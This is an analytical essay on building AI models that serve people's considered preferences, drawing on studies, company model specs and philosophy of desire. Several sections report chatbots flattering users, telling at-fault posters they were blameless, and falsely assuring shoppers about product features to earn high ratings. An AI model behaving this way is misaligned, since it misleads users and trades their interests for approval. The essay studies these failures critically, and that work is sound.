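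In another of their studies, people said they wanted emotional support and validation much more from those close to them than from an AI. A designer couldn't conclude from this that people who pick a flattering chatbot are giving in to something they reject, because wanting more sympathy from a friend doesn't mean refusing it from a chatbot, and the two studies had different participants. Most people would also readily admit that they like to feel understood. They could still be wrong about why they felt that way, as Nisbett and Wilson's students were when they blamed a teacher's accent for a dislike that came from his cold manner.

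The longest of these studies lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people, some of whom used no chatbot. The others had 12 conversations about personal matters, many about doubtful decisions such as ending a friendship or going without sleep. People with the flattering chatbot felt more understood and were in a better mood after their conversations than people with the neutral one. But over the three weeks they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they didn't spend less time with others.

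People can recognise flattery when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots an average of 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. Some people who prefer a flattering chatbot may therefore recognise the flattery and like it anyway.

Flattery can also mislead someone who has no wish for it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule with help from a popular chatbot. Its default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the answer. The paper shows that an ideally rational person would also become more confident if a helper kept supplying evidence that fitted his existing beliefs. If he then gives the chatbot a thumbs-up, he does so because he wrongly thinks it has helped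 him find the rule, not because he craves praise.

### Doubts about choices and about statements

When what people do differs from what they say, the difference doesn't show which is closer to what they really prefer. Suppose a Twitter user replies to hostile tweets every day but says in a survey that she doesn't want to see them. She may mean her survey answer but be hooked, like the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of engagement. She may enjoy the tweets but give the respectable answer, like Caplan's drinker. Or she may be replying because she objects to them. The company would have the same replies and survey answer in all three cases.

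The company could offer her a setting that hides hostile tweets. If she turned it on knowing nobody would see, that would be good evidence that she isn't hiding a taste for them. But as with the app that blocks videos, the company would still have to assume that she judges better when making that choice than when replying.

Measuring what happens to people afterwards has a similar limitation. The flattering chatbot lowered satisfaction with other people by about a fifth of a point. A user might accept that in exchange for a confidant who is available at three in the morning, or she might be horrified by it. She can learn the likely effect from the experiment, but she would still have to judge whether the trade is acceptable.

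The evidence gives companies a reason not to rely on engagement or approval alone. Twitter's ranking algorithm selected political tweets that users wanted slightly less, on average, than the newest political tweets from accounts they followed. OpenAI released an update shortly after favourable user tests, then had to withdraw it. The companies might have noticed these problems earlier if they had asked different questions.

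### What the companies say their chatbots should do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic also uses its document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), to train its chatbot Claude. The document's test for acceptable reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. A man could have Claude write his tax letters because he never wants to learn how. But the test would rule out a woman's habit of consulting Claude before every call to her sister if she wished she didn't, even if she rated its answers highly.

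According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec commits the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. It also makes avoiding sycophancy a default behaviour. A model may adjust its tone to hints from the user, but it should depart from defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity only when the user explicitly asks. Under that rule, a model shouldn't infer from a user's good mood or a run of approving replies that the user wants it to be less truthful.

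The two tests can give different answers. On reflection, someone might endorse an hour of nightly gossip with a chatbot even though it did her no good, and she might benefit from daily exercise reminders that she would never endorse. Anthropic's test lets the person decide, but the model usually has to guess what she would say after thinking about it. OpenAI's test requires someone to decide what counts as a benefit.

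Neither document is evidence that models behave as it describes. Anthropic says that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI says that its released models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released the update that made its model more flattering.

OpenAI has since measured how well its models comply. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested them on 596 short conversations covering the parts of the document about text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the conversations by importance or by how often such cases come up. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, although the researchers checked the marking instructions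 against human judgements. They give no separate score for sycophancy.

Outside evidence is less encouraging, but older. Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of them that they were not at fault. The forum's verdicts aren't always right, and these tests came before Anthropic published its current constitution.

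Both sets of tests use only single short exchanges. That may be enough to catch empty praise, but reliance builds up over weeks. A chatbot could answer the woman sensibly each time she asked about her sister, and only the number of times she asked would suggest a habit she might not endorse.

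## Trials of asking people what they endorse

An assistant that follows people's endorsed preferences has to find out what those preferences are, and the obvious way is to ask. Researchers have tried requesting written instructions, holding a guided conversation, and waiting to ask until people know how a decision turned out. Most of these trials dealt with subjects like lotteries and televisions, where few people have a motive they would disown.

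### Instructions compared with past choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their choices while writing. For each participant, the researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 the 13 choices and another copy the instructions. Each copy predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. Participants had a reason to write carefully because their bonus could depend on a lottery that one of the agents picked for them.

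The agent given past choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent given instructions was right 71% of the time. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, so neither kind of information added much. Two past choices could be as useful as the average set of instructions, provided they weren't from the easiest questions. The choices worked better for 46% of people, the instructions worked better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest.

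Most of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of writing instructions, so it supports revealed preferences less than it first appears to. When Claude wrote the instructions based on a person's choices, an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 74%. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's own averaged 239. Someone who writes "take the bigger prize unless the odds are terrible" hasn't said how bad the odds have to be, but she hasn't rejected any of her motives either.

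The experiment also couldn't have detected a disavowed motive, because the researchers scored both agents against the person's later choices. Suppose a man writes that he wants to avoid long shots, means it, and then takes one. This scoring would penalize the agent that followed his instructions and reward an agent that copied his weakness. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices diverge, for example because of impatience or a wish to give respectable answers, but they leave such cases to future research.

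One of their results is more relevant to the problem. Some of the lottery pairs tested for a well-known inconsistency, in which a person prefers a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefers a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice the preference shouldn't change. For each extra inconsistency of this general kind, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent with the instructions, but only 2.6 points lower for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more inconsistencies may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But some of them might call the pattern a mistake if someone pointed it out, and an agent that reproduced it would then serve them badly. The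 experiment measured only predictive accuracy, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When they had to choose one of the two agents, 56% of those for whom it made a difference chose the better one, which is not reliably better than chance. When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, an agent given both kinds of evidence followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% if it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A company that gives its assistant both may therefore unintentionally influence which one the assistant follows through its choice of model.

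### Broad priorities and specific requests

The wording of the question affects how useful the answer is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed records from 1,396 people who had said how much they cared about seven qualities in AI answers, such as factuality and creativity, and had then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. People who prioritised a quality tended to favour models that other people saw as strong on it. But they didn't favour answers that scored higher on the text features the researchers had chosen to represent it.

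People who asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. Their broad priorities didn't predict this difference. An assistant would therefore probably learn more by asking the woman with the book a specific question, such as whether to stop the videos at nine, than by asking how much she values learning.

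A mismatch between stated priorities and ratings isn't evidence of a disavowed motive either, because someone who says she wants accuracy and then rewards long answers may be treating length as a sign of accuracy. Individual tastes were also hard to learn from a median of six conversations per person. Information about the person improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people generally like improved them by 1.11.

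### A conversation that builds a reward model

A written instruction does not help people work out what they think. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that tries to do so. The user names a value, such as respect, and the software shows her a few examples of an agent's behaviour, chosen to differ from one another. She says whether each is respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she could consider. She replies, and if her idea of respect has changed, she goes through the examples again.

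Next, the system finds the example it is least sure about, using

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

The model's uncertainty is 0.9 if it gives the two labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.1 if it gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The user also explains her view of the most uncertain example. The language model then reads the entire conversation each time it judges new behaviour, and its judgements serve as a personal reward function.

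In the first of two studies, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid treated the other agents with respect. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk when it couldn't avoid harming someone. Everyone labelled 50 scenarios after the conversation, and the researchers tested how well each method predicted labels it hadn't been given. The main comparison was a similar system that collected examples and explanations without the reflective discussion. The researchers also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels from each person.

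| Method | Respect (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The conversation improved accuracy in both studies, but the second had only nine people, so the size of its improvement is very uncertain. The conversation needed only four to six examples per person. With 30 examples, a simple network did better on the car dilemmas. Pooling everyone's labels worked there because people largely agreed. They agreed much less about respect. Blair and colleagues counted 12 features that participants used to judge it, and only one pair of participants used exactly the same set.

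The labels may not be a neutral test, because people gave them after talking to the system. In interviews, several participants said that its guesses and suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. The reflective model, unlike the comparison system, had a record of those conversations. Some of its nine-point gain may therefore come from predicting opinions that the system had helped to form. Labels collected before the conversation, or a few weeks later, would help show how much of the gain came from this.

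Newer systems are designed to ask better questions. *GUIDE* (Tiwari and Jabarian, 2026) combines a language model with a statistical method for choosing what to ask next, and starts from general knowledge about the subject. In tests on investment decisions, the system made better recommendations early in the conversation than the alternatives. But the investors were simulations, which can't reconsider what they want the way the people in Blair and colleagues' studies did.

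### Feedback after the outcome

People may approve of advice because they don't yet know what will come of it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the example of a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot tells him that a set has it, he buys the set and gives the chatbot a high rating, and then he finds out that the claim was false. The researchers distinguish two ways of estimating how much an answer helped him:

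foresight value = expected utility, given what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what a separate model of the world predicts

A chatbot can raise the first by making him too optimistic, but it can't raise the second that way if the model of the world isn't given the conversation.

Liang and colleagues trained one version of a shopping chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A language model played the customer and gave the feedback during training. Then 200 real people each tried one of the versions. Each had a requirement to meet, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

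| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The utility score was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. It was almost impossible to tell from the first ratings that one chatbot was much worse for people than the other.

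However, hindsight corrects mistaken beliefs but not unwanted motives. The two values are based on the same preferences and differ only in the outcomes assumed. The shoppers needed the same television before and after they learned the truth. The woman already knows what happens when she opens the videos, so she has no mistaken belief to correct, and her regret the next morning remains ambiguous.

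The hospital donor might learn something about why he gave £50 from a list of his gifts that showed which ones his colleagues could see. He wouldn't learn why from hearing what the hospital bought with the money. Seeing the list would also be a kind of hindsight, but the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study learned only about products.

### Observers and the true self

A company could ask human raters or an AI model, rather than the user, which of the user's motives are really her own. Psychologists have studied how people make this judgement by asking them about someone's "true self", meaning who that person really is deep down.

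Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, gave 54 students one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels pulled towards discrimination and acts on the feeling. In the other, he believes in favouring his own race but sometimes feels pulled towards equality and acts on that. In both stories, he wishes the pull would go away. The students rated four statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree).

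| Statement | Pull towards equality | Pull towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| His true self draws him that way | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| He actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His feelings draw him that way | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him that way | 6.33 | 6.59 |

Only the first two rows show a statistically reliable difference. The students gave similar accounts of Jim's feelings and beliefs in both stories, but they were more willing to treat the urge as his own when it was towards equality. A learner that deferred to Jim's reflective view would help him resist his urge in both stories, but whether it should do so is a separate moral question.

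Moral views also affect what people call weakness of will. In another of the experiments, people read about a hired killer who breaks his own resolution. In one story, he decides to quit but kills again for the money. In the other, he decides to carry on but doesn't, because he feels that killing is wrong. Average agreement that he had shown weakness of will was 5.73 out of 9 when he ended up doing wrong and 2.74 when he ended up doing right.

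Observers with different moral views can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same person. Newman and colleagues describe an earlier study by Newman, Knobe and the psychologist Paul Bloom, in which a man's feelings about homosexuality conflicted with his beliefs. In one version, he felt distaste for it but believed on reflection that it was acceptable. In the other, he was attracted to men but believed that homosexuality was wrong. Neither liberals nor conservatives consistently sided with his beliefs or with his feelings. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief belonged to his true self and the condemning belief didn't, while conservatives tended to say the reverse.

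In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two other studies from the original paper with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed, for example from sexist to egalitarian or from atheist to religious. They rated how far each change came from the person's true self on a nine-point scale. Liberals gave liberal changes an average of 6.11 and conservative changes 4.89. Conservatives gave liberal changes an average of 5.57 and conservative changes 6.63. The political difference was much larger than in the original study.

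People were also more likely to attribute a change to the true self when it was for the better. In a story about alcoholism, about 65% did so for a change for the better, compared with 35% for a change for the worse. The pattern didn't hold in every story, and it was reversed in one about a boss. Lee and Feldman left out the study of the man in conflict over homosexuality, partly because they considered its subject sensitive, so their results support its conclusion only indirectly.

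These findings are a problem for any company that asks raters what users really want. If its raters think Caplan's drinker really wants to be sober, they may be right, but many of them would probably think so whatever he wanted. Hiring raters with different politics could lead to a different judgment of the same user. An AI model that learned from such raters, or from human writing in general, may well have the same tendency, although these experiments tested only people.

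A designer could check for it with mirrored cases like the two stories about Jim. If the model says that one urge is his own and the other isn't, it is judging the urges and not his attitude to them. It may also help to ask narrower questions. The students were fairly even-handed about what Jim felt and believed, so raters might also be even-handed about whether a user has said she wants to be rid of a habit. (With 54 students, the experiment could have missed a small bias in those answers too.)

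### Whether to trust the answer

Even if the assistant asks the user directly, the question may create the preference it is supposed to find. Blair and colleagues accept this and treat helping people form preferences as part of the purpose. That seems reasonable when someone has never thought about the question, and few people have thought about respect among apple-picking agents. It is riskier when the person already has a motive. If the donor decides after a twenty-minute conversation that he has always wanted to be admired, he may have discovered a real motive or accepted a plausible suggestion. The assistant could ask him again a month later, without repeating the conversation, and check whether his giving has changed.

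People may also give the answer they think others would approve of. This is the main danger with concealed motives, but the trials provide the least evidence about it. Nobody has much reason to hide how they feel about a lottery. The car dilemmas were more sensitive, since some involved pedestrians of different social status. But a participant who hid a preference for saving high-status people during the conversation could hide it again when labelling the scenarios. The system would then score well by predicting the false answers. Asking about the true self could make people more likely to give approved answers. Lee and Feldman found that people saw the true self somewhat more in changes that fitted social norms, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.30 for the political stories.

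Ellis and Huang's bonus suggests a partial remedy, which is to have the assistant act on what people say. Suppose the donor who hides his motive says he cares only about the patients. His assistant could then start making all his gifts anonymously, which would give him a reason to correct it, provided he trusted that nobody else would see the correction. The donor who doesn't recognise his motive might be surprised to find that he minds the anonymity.

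The interviewer can also steer the answer. Kulveit warned that a carefully chosen question can favour one part of a person over another, and Blair and colleagues' participants said that the system's suggestions had influenced them. The researchers didn't vary those suggestions, so their studies can't show how much different ones would have changed people's answers. A designer could test this by randomly giving similar users different opening questions. If people first asked about rest endorse the videos, and people first asked about learning endorse the book, the opening question largely determined the result.

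Steering is harder to prevent in an interview than in Liang and colleagues' shop. A chatbot's claim that a television has 8K resolution can be checked against the television. The woman may form her considered view of her evenings during the conversation meant to measure it, so there may be nothing independent to check it against. A company can at least avoid training the interviewer to prefer one answer. If a video app runs the interview, its assistant shouldn't earn a higher reward when she decides she is happy to keep watching.

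## Which motives should count

Suppose the interviewer has nothing to gain from the answer, and the woman consistently says that she would rather read than watch videos. A designer who then helps her read assumes that her considered wish should count for more than her craving. Philosophers have defended that assumption, but the hardest case for it is a boy in a novel whose conscience is worse than the motive he disavows.

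### Wanting to want something

The best-known defence is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or lack another desire. If someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

Wanting to have a desire differs from wanting to act on it, and the difference matters for how an assistant words its questions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it, so an assistant that got him some would have misunderstood him. An assistant should ask people which desires they want to act on, because they may welcome a desire for other reasons.

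Frankfurt then compares two addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. The other never considers which of his desires should win. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, a term he also applies to animals and very young children. Later in the essay, Frankfurt describes a third addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would renew it if it faded.

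A learner that only counted doses would treat all three addicts alike. One that followed second-order volitions would help the first addict refrain and leave the third alone, but it would have no basis for deciding how to treat the wanton, who has no such volitions.

The hospital donor who doesn't recognise his motive is in a similar position. Frankfurt allows that people can want something without knowing it, or while sincerely believing they don't. So the donor can want admiration, but he can't have taken a side for or against a desire he is unaware of. An assistant would have to tell him about the desire or guess which side he would take.

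### Why the higher desire should win

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked what gives second-order volitions their authority. He argued that they are themselves only desires, so bringing them into a conflict just increases the number of competing desires. Suppose the unwilling addict's desire for the drug has a strength of 5, his desire to refrain has a strength of 3, and his wish for the desire to refrain to prevail has a strength of 1. Even with the wish added to the desire to refrain, the desire for the drug is stronger, 5 to 4. If the wish should settle the matter anyway, its strength can't be the reason. A person could also be a wanton about his second-order volitions and not care which of them prevailed.

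Frankfurt saw that someone could form higher-order desires without end. He answered that a person can commit himself to one desire so decisively that no further question arises. Watson thought this was arbitrary, because refusing to form another desire doesn't explain why the last one has authority.

Watson's own answer was that valuing something differs from desiring it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees anything good in what they want. Watson identifies people's values with the principles and ends that they would say make for a good and defensible life, if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. People usually begin by asking what is worth doing, and their wishes about their own desires follow from the answer. On this view, the woman wants to act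 on her desire to read because she thinks reading is worth more, and an assistant should care about that judgement.

Watson allows that a desire with no value in it can still provide a reason to get rid of it, since frustrated desires are unpleasant. Satisfying the desire is one way to do that, but he also mentions tranquillisers and cold showers. An assistant that took the unwilling addict's suffering seriously could therefore help him find treatment for withdrawal rather than the drug.

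He also warns against treating appetites only as problems. People value meals partly because they get hungry, and most would feel they had lost something if a tasteless capsule fed them and took their hunger away. The woman may likewise value an occasional silly evening of videos, which she wouldn't enjoy if she felt no pull towards them. An assistant that removed the pull altogether would do more than she had asked.

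This distinction doesn't make values easier to observe. Valuing something partly means wanting it, and wanting it means being disposed to pursue it, so Watson concedes that valuing and wanting are hard to tell apart by behaviour. A designer can learn from his account what to look for, but would still need to ask the person at a calm moment when the answer can be trusted. A desire can also affect someone's judgement while it lasts, so a person may call the drug worthwhile only when he craves it.

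Upbringing, like appetite, can move people against their judgement. Watson describes a man who was brought up to think divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it, although he sees no reason to stay married. He will probably call divorce wicked and feel guilty about it. Watson says this attitude isn't one of the man's values, because it rests only on his upbringing. A learner that treated guilt and moral language as signs of a person's values would mistake his aversion to divorce for one of them.

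### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has learned that helping a slave escape is stealing, and his conscience torments him. He sets out to report Jim, meets two men hunting for runaways, and finds he can't do it. He lets them think his father is on the raft with smallpox, and they keep away. Later he writes to Jim's owner to say where Jim is. Then he remembers how kind Jim has been to him, tears up the letter and decides that he will go to hell.

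Huck thinks he has failed morally, while most readers think he has done something good, according to Metapsychology's review of *Unprincipled Virtue*, a book by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Arpaly and Schroeder call this inverse akrasia in *Praise, blame and the whole self* (1999). Huck acts against his own judgement, as weak-willed people do, but what he does is better than what he thinks he should do.

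They use such cases against theories that identify the real self with reflection or second-order volitions. Their alternative, the Whole Self theory, ties praise and blame to how well the motives behind an act fit into someone's personality. A motive is well integrated if it runs deep and doesn't conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. Huck's sympathy can be well integrated even though he has never approved of it. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a group of theories on which a person's true cares are hers whether or not she endorses them or even knows about them.

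A learner that followed Huck's moral judgement would correctly identify what he believed and help him finish the letter. If he said that his affection for Jim kept making him do wrong, it might remind him of his duty whenever he wavered, just as it reminds the woman about her book.

Frankfurt's test gives a less definite result. A second-order volition is a desire to act on a particular desire, and a person can want to act on a desire he thinks is wicked. When Huck tears up the letter, he seems to choose his sympathy and accept the consequences. If a learner had asked him the day before which desire should win, he would probably have said the opposite. On Watson's account, the result depends on whether Huck really judges that Jim should go back or only feels guilty because of how adults raised him. Huck offers no argument for slavery beyond what they taught him, but he doesn't seem to doubt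 what they taught.

Some philosophers reject this reading of the novel. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading doesn't support the lessons that Arpaly and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett have drawn from it, especially given the last part of the book, where Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's absurdly elaborate escape plan and so prolongs Jim's captivity. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* proposes that Huck isn't weak-willed, and that he can't bring himself to betray Jim because of the kind of person he takes himself to be. If so, his sense of who he is already conflicts with his stated judgement, and a learner could find evidence of that in how he describes himself. But for a designer, it is enough that someone like the Huck Arpaly and Schroeder describe could exist, whatever Twain had in mind.

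The experiments on the true self give a reason for caution about calling Huck's sympathy the real Huck, since observers tend to credit the true self with whatever they approve of. A well-integrated motive can also be a bad one. The manager who favours men may have a preference that is deep and fits well with his friendships and his jokes. If so, a learner that served whichever motives were best integrated would help him discriminate, just as it would help Huck free Jim.

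Deciding whom to praise is also different from deciding what to help with. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) asks why the same act earns some people much less praise than others, and mentions the suspicious fervour of Emma Bovary's religious devotion. A hospital donor who wants admiration may deserve less praise than one who cares about patients, but £50 from either buys the same equipment, and an assistant could reasonably help both send it.

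Huck's case is persuasive largely because any mistake would harm Jim. A designer could forbid the assistant to help anyone return a person to slavery, whatever the user endorses, and let the user's endorsement decide everything else. That is a good rule, but it doesn't cover cases where only the user suffers. Watson mentions a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the devil's work and sees no reason at all to act on them. An assistant that followed his considered view would help him suppress them for the rest of his life. He disavows those desires as sincerely as the addict disavows his craving, but many people would say that he is wrong to do so and the addict is right.

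### Discarding suspect choices

Economists who advise governments have a similar problem, because they usually judge whether a policy makes people better off by what people choose. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to keep using choices when the choices conflict. Under their rule, published in 2009, option x beats option y if the person never picks y when x is available, in any of the choices that count. The evaluator can stop counting a choice if there is good evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose that the woman could have had either the book or the videos in each of these situations:

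| Situation | What she picks |
|---|---|
| Tonight, with her phone beside her | Videos |
| Tonight, with her phone in another room | Book |
| Today, choosing for tomorrow | Book |

If all three choices count, the rule ranks neither option above the other. If the evaluator discards the first choice, the book wins. The videos win only if the evaluator discards the other two.

Under this rule, the rankings can't go round in a circle. Suppose the book beat the videos, the videos beat a walk and the walk beat the book. If she were offered all three in a choice that counts, she would have to pick one, but whichever she picked, an option that supposedly beats it would have been available, which contradicts the definition. So an evaluator can always find at least one option that nothing else beats, however erratic the person is.

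Which motives count depends almost entirely on which choices the evaluator discards as mistakes. The woman knows what happens when she opens the app, so her choice of videos may not qualify as a misunderstanding. The addict's choice is easier to call a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel argued in earlier work that cues such as a familiar street can make an addict's brain badly overestimate how rewarding a drug will be, and that much drug use is therefore a mistake. Huck understands what both of his options would mean for Jim. His clearest factual error may be the belief that he will go to hell for helping Jim, and he helps him anyway. An evaluator could discard the letter only by making the moral judgement that Huck's upbringing is a source of error.

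Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that all methods that clean up preferences need something outside the preferences to determine which conditions are suspect or how much information is enough. They add that such methods work only by removal, so they can exclude an obviously distorted choice but don't explain what is valuable about the choices that remain.

In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that much of behavioural economics treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, whose true preferences would appear if the errors were removed. But no psychological theory includes such an agent. They imagined someone with perfect information, memory and self-control who comes to a cafeteria counter. He might still feel more like cake when the cake is at the front and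 more like fruit when the fruit is. Because he has made no error of reasoning, there is nothing to correct and no single preference underneath.

If they are right, the woman may have no hidden ranking of books and videos for a learner to recover. She can still ask for an app that blocks the videos, and an assistant can give it to her without assuming that there is a rational agent inside her. The objection applies to a designer who claims to have found her true preferences and uses them to justify overriding her.

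Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, also worries that satisfying the preferences of a person's perfectly rational self might do nothing for the actual person, who could find the result dull or upsetting. He distinguishes behavioural preferences from genuine ones. In an example he adapts from Daniel Hausman, Jill drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. Her behavioural preference, which takes the promise into account, is for water, while her genuine preference, which reflects only what attracts or repels her, is for wine. Fanciullo argues that choice is closely connected only with behavioural preference, and welfare only with genuine preference.

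This distinction complicates using endorsement as the test. If welfare depends on what attracts people, the woman may be better off with the videos. She approves of reading, but she may not be attracted to it, just as people approve of going to the dentist without looking forward to it. An assistant would need to find out whether she enjoys the book once she has started it. Huck's case is easier because he is fond of Jim and dreads what his conscience requires.

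### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want under better conditions, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew more, he would want box B. Under the full proposal, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes agreed.

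Eliezer Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition for humanity as a whole, and applying it to one person leaves out the requirement that people agree. It works well for the unwilling addict, who wishes he didn't have the craving and would probably wish this more strongly if he learned more about addiction.

In Huck's case, the conditions conflict. If he knew more about Jim's life and had longer to think, he might well reject slavery. But the person Huck wishes he were is a respectable boy who would have posted the letter. An AI that first made him more like that boy and then gave him time to think might reach a different result from one that reversed the order. Growing up further together should help if Jim is among the people he grows up with.

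Yudkowsky named several such difficulties. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, and distance is how hard the result would be to explain to the person now. The addict's distance is short because he would agree at once, while Huck might need years of argument. An assistant could act freely when the distance is short and otherwise only raise the subject. It would then help the addict and argue with Huck, which seems about right, but Jim would remain in danger while the argument lasted.

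### Adding up partial preferences

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong, who had helped prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify what someone wants, published a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into one utility function. It starts from partial preferences, the small comparisons people make in their heads when they imagine how things could go. An AI could learn these from short hypothetical questions, without having to work out what the person would want after a thousand years of thought. The method also uses people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, to raise or lower the weights of the others. Armstrong accepted that any such method includes some arbitrary choices, and he aimed for an adequate result rather than a perfect one.

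Suppose the addict's desire for the drug has a weight of 6 and his desire to stay sober a weight of 4. He dislikes the first desire, so the method halves its weight to 3, and the desire to stay sober prevails. Now suppose Huck's sympathy for Jim has a weight of 6 and his sense of duty to Jim's owner a weight of 4. Huck dislikes his sympathy, so the method halves its weight to 3 as well and favors returning Jim. With these weights, any discount of more than a third changes the outcome in both cases, so no single discount can favor both the addict's sobriety and Jim's freedom.

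Armstrong's full proposal uses more than two numbers. Huck also feels gratitude to Jim, hates the thought of betraying a friend and is miserable when he pictures Jim in chains. If the method counts each of these separately, their total may still favor helping Jim after the discount. Fewer of the addict's other wishes may support his craving. This approach is close to Arpaly and Schroeder's idea of integration, and it has the same weakness, because a man who has built his friendships and his evenings around a drug also has many partial preferences that support taking it.

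### Judging a life by how it looks later

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the observation that an AI system changes the preferences it is trying to satisfy. They let the system seek a person's well-being only within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns reflective endorsement:

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happens between the person and the system up to time T, and θ_T represents her preferences at time T. D measures her dissatisfaction with τ, judged by θ_T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the system may cause. J is the resulting score.

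The answer depends on the choice of T, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. Suppose an assistant gives the unwilling addict the drug whenever he asks, and ε is 0.3. These scores are invented:

| When he looks back | Dissatisfaction D | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| An hour after a dose | 0.1 | Yes |
| The next morning | 0.7 | No |
| Five years later, sober | 0.9 | No |
| Five years later, no longer wanting to stop | 0.2 | Yes |

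The last row is the worrying one because the assistant would pass by wearing down his resistance. Huck's verdict on having helped Jim would vary in the same way. He might regret it that night. At thirty, he might be proud of it if he had moved among abolitionists, or ashamed of it if he had inherited a plantation. Kanwal and Tran mention averaging over a period instead of using a single date. That would make the result less sensitive to one bad morning, but it wouldn't determine which of the two futures should count.

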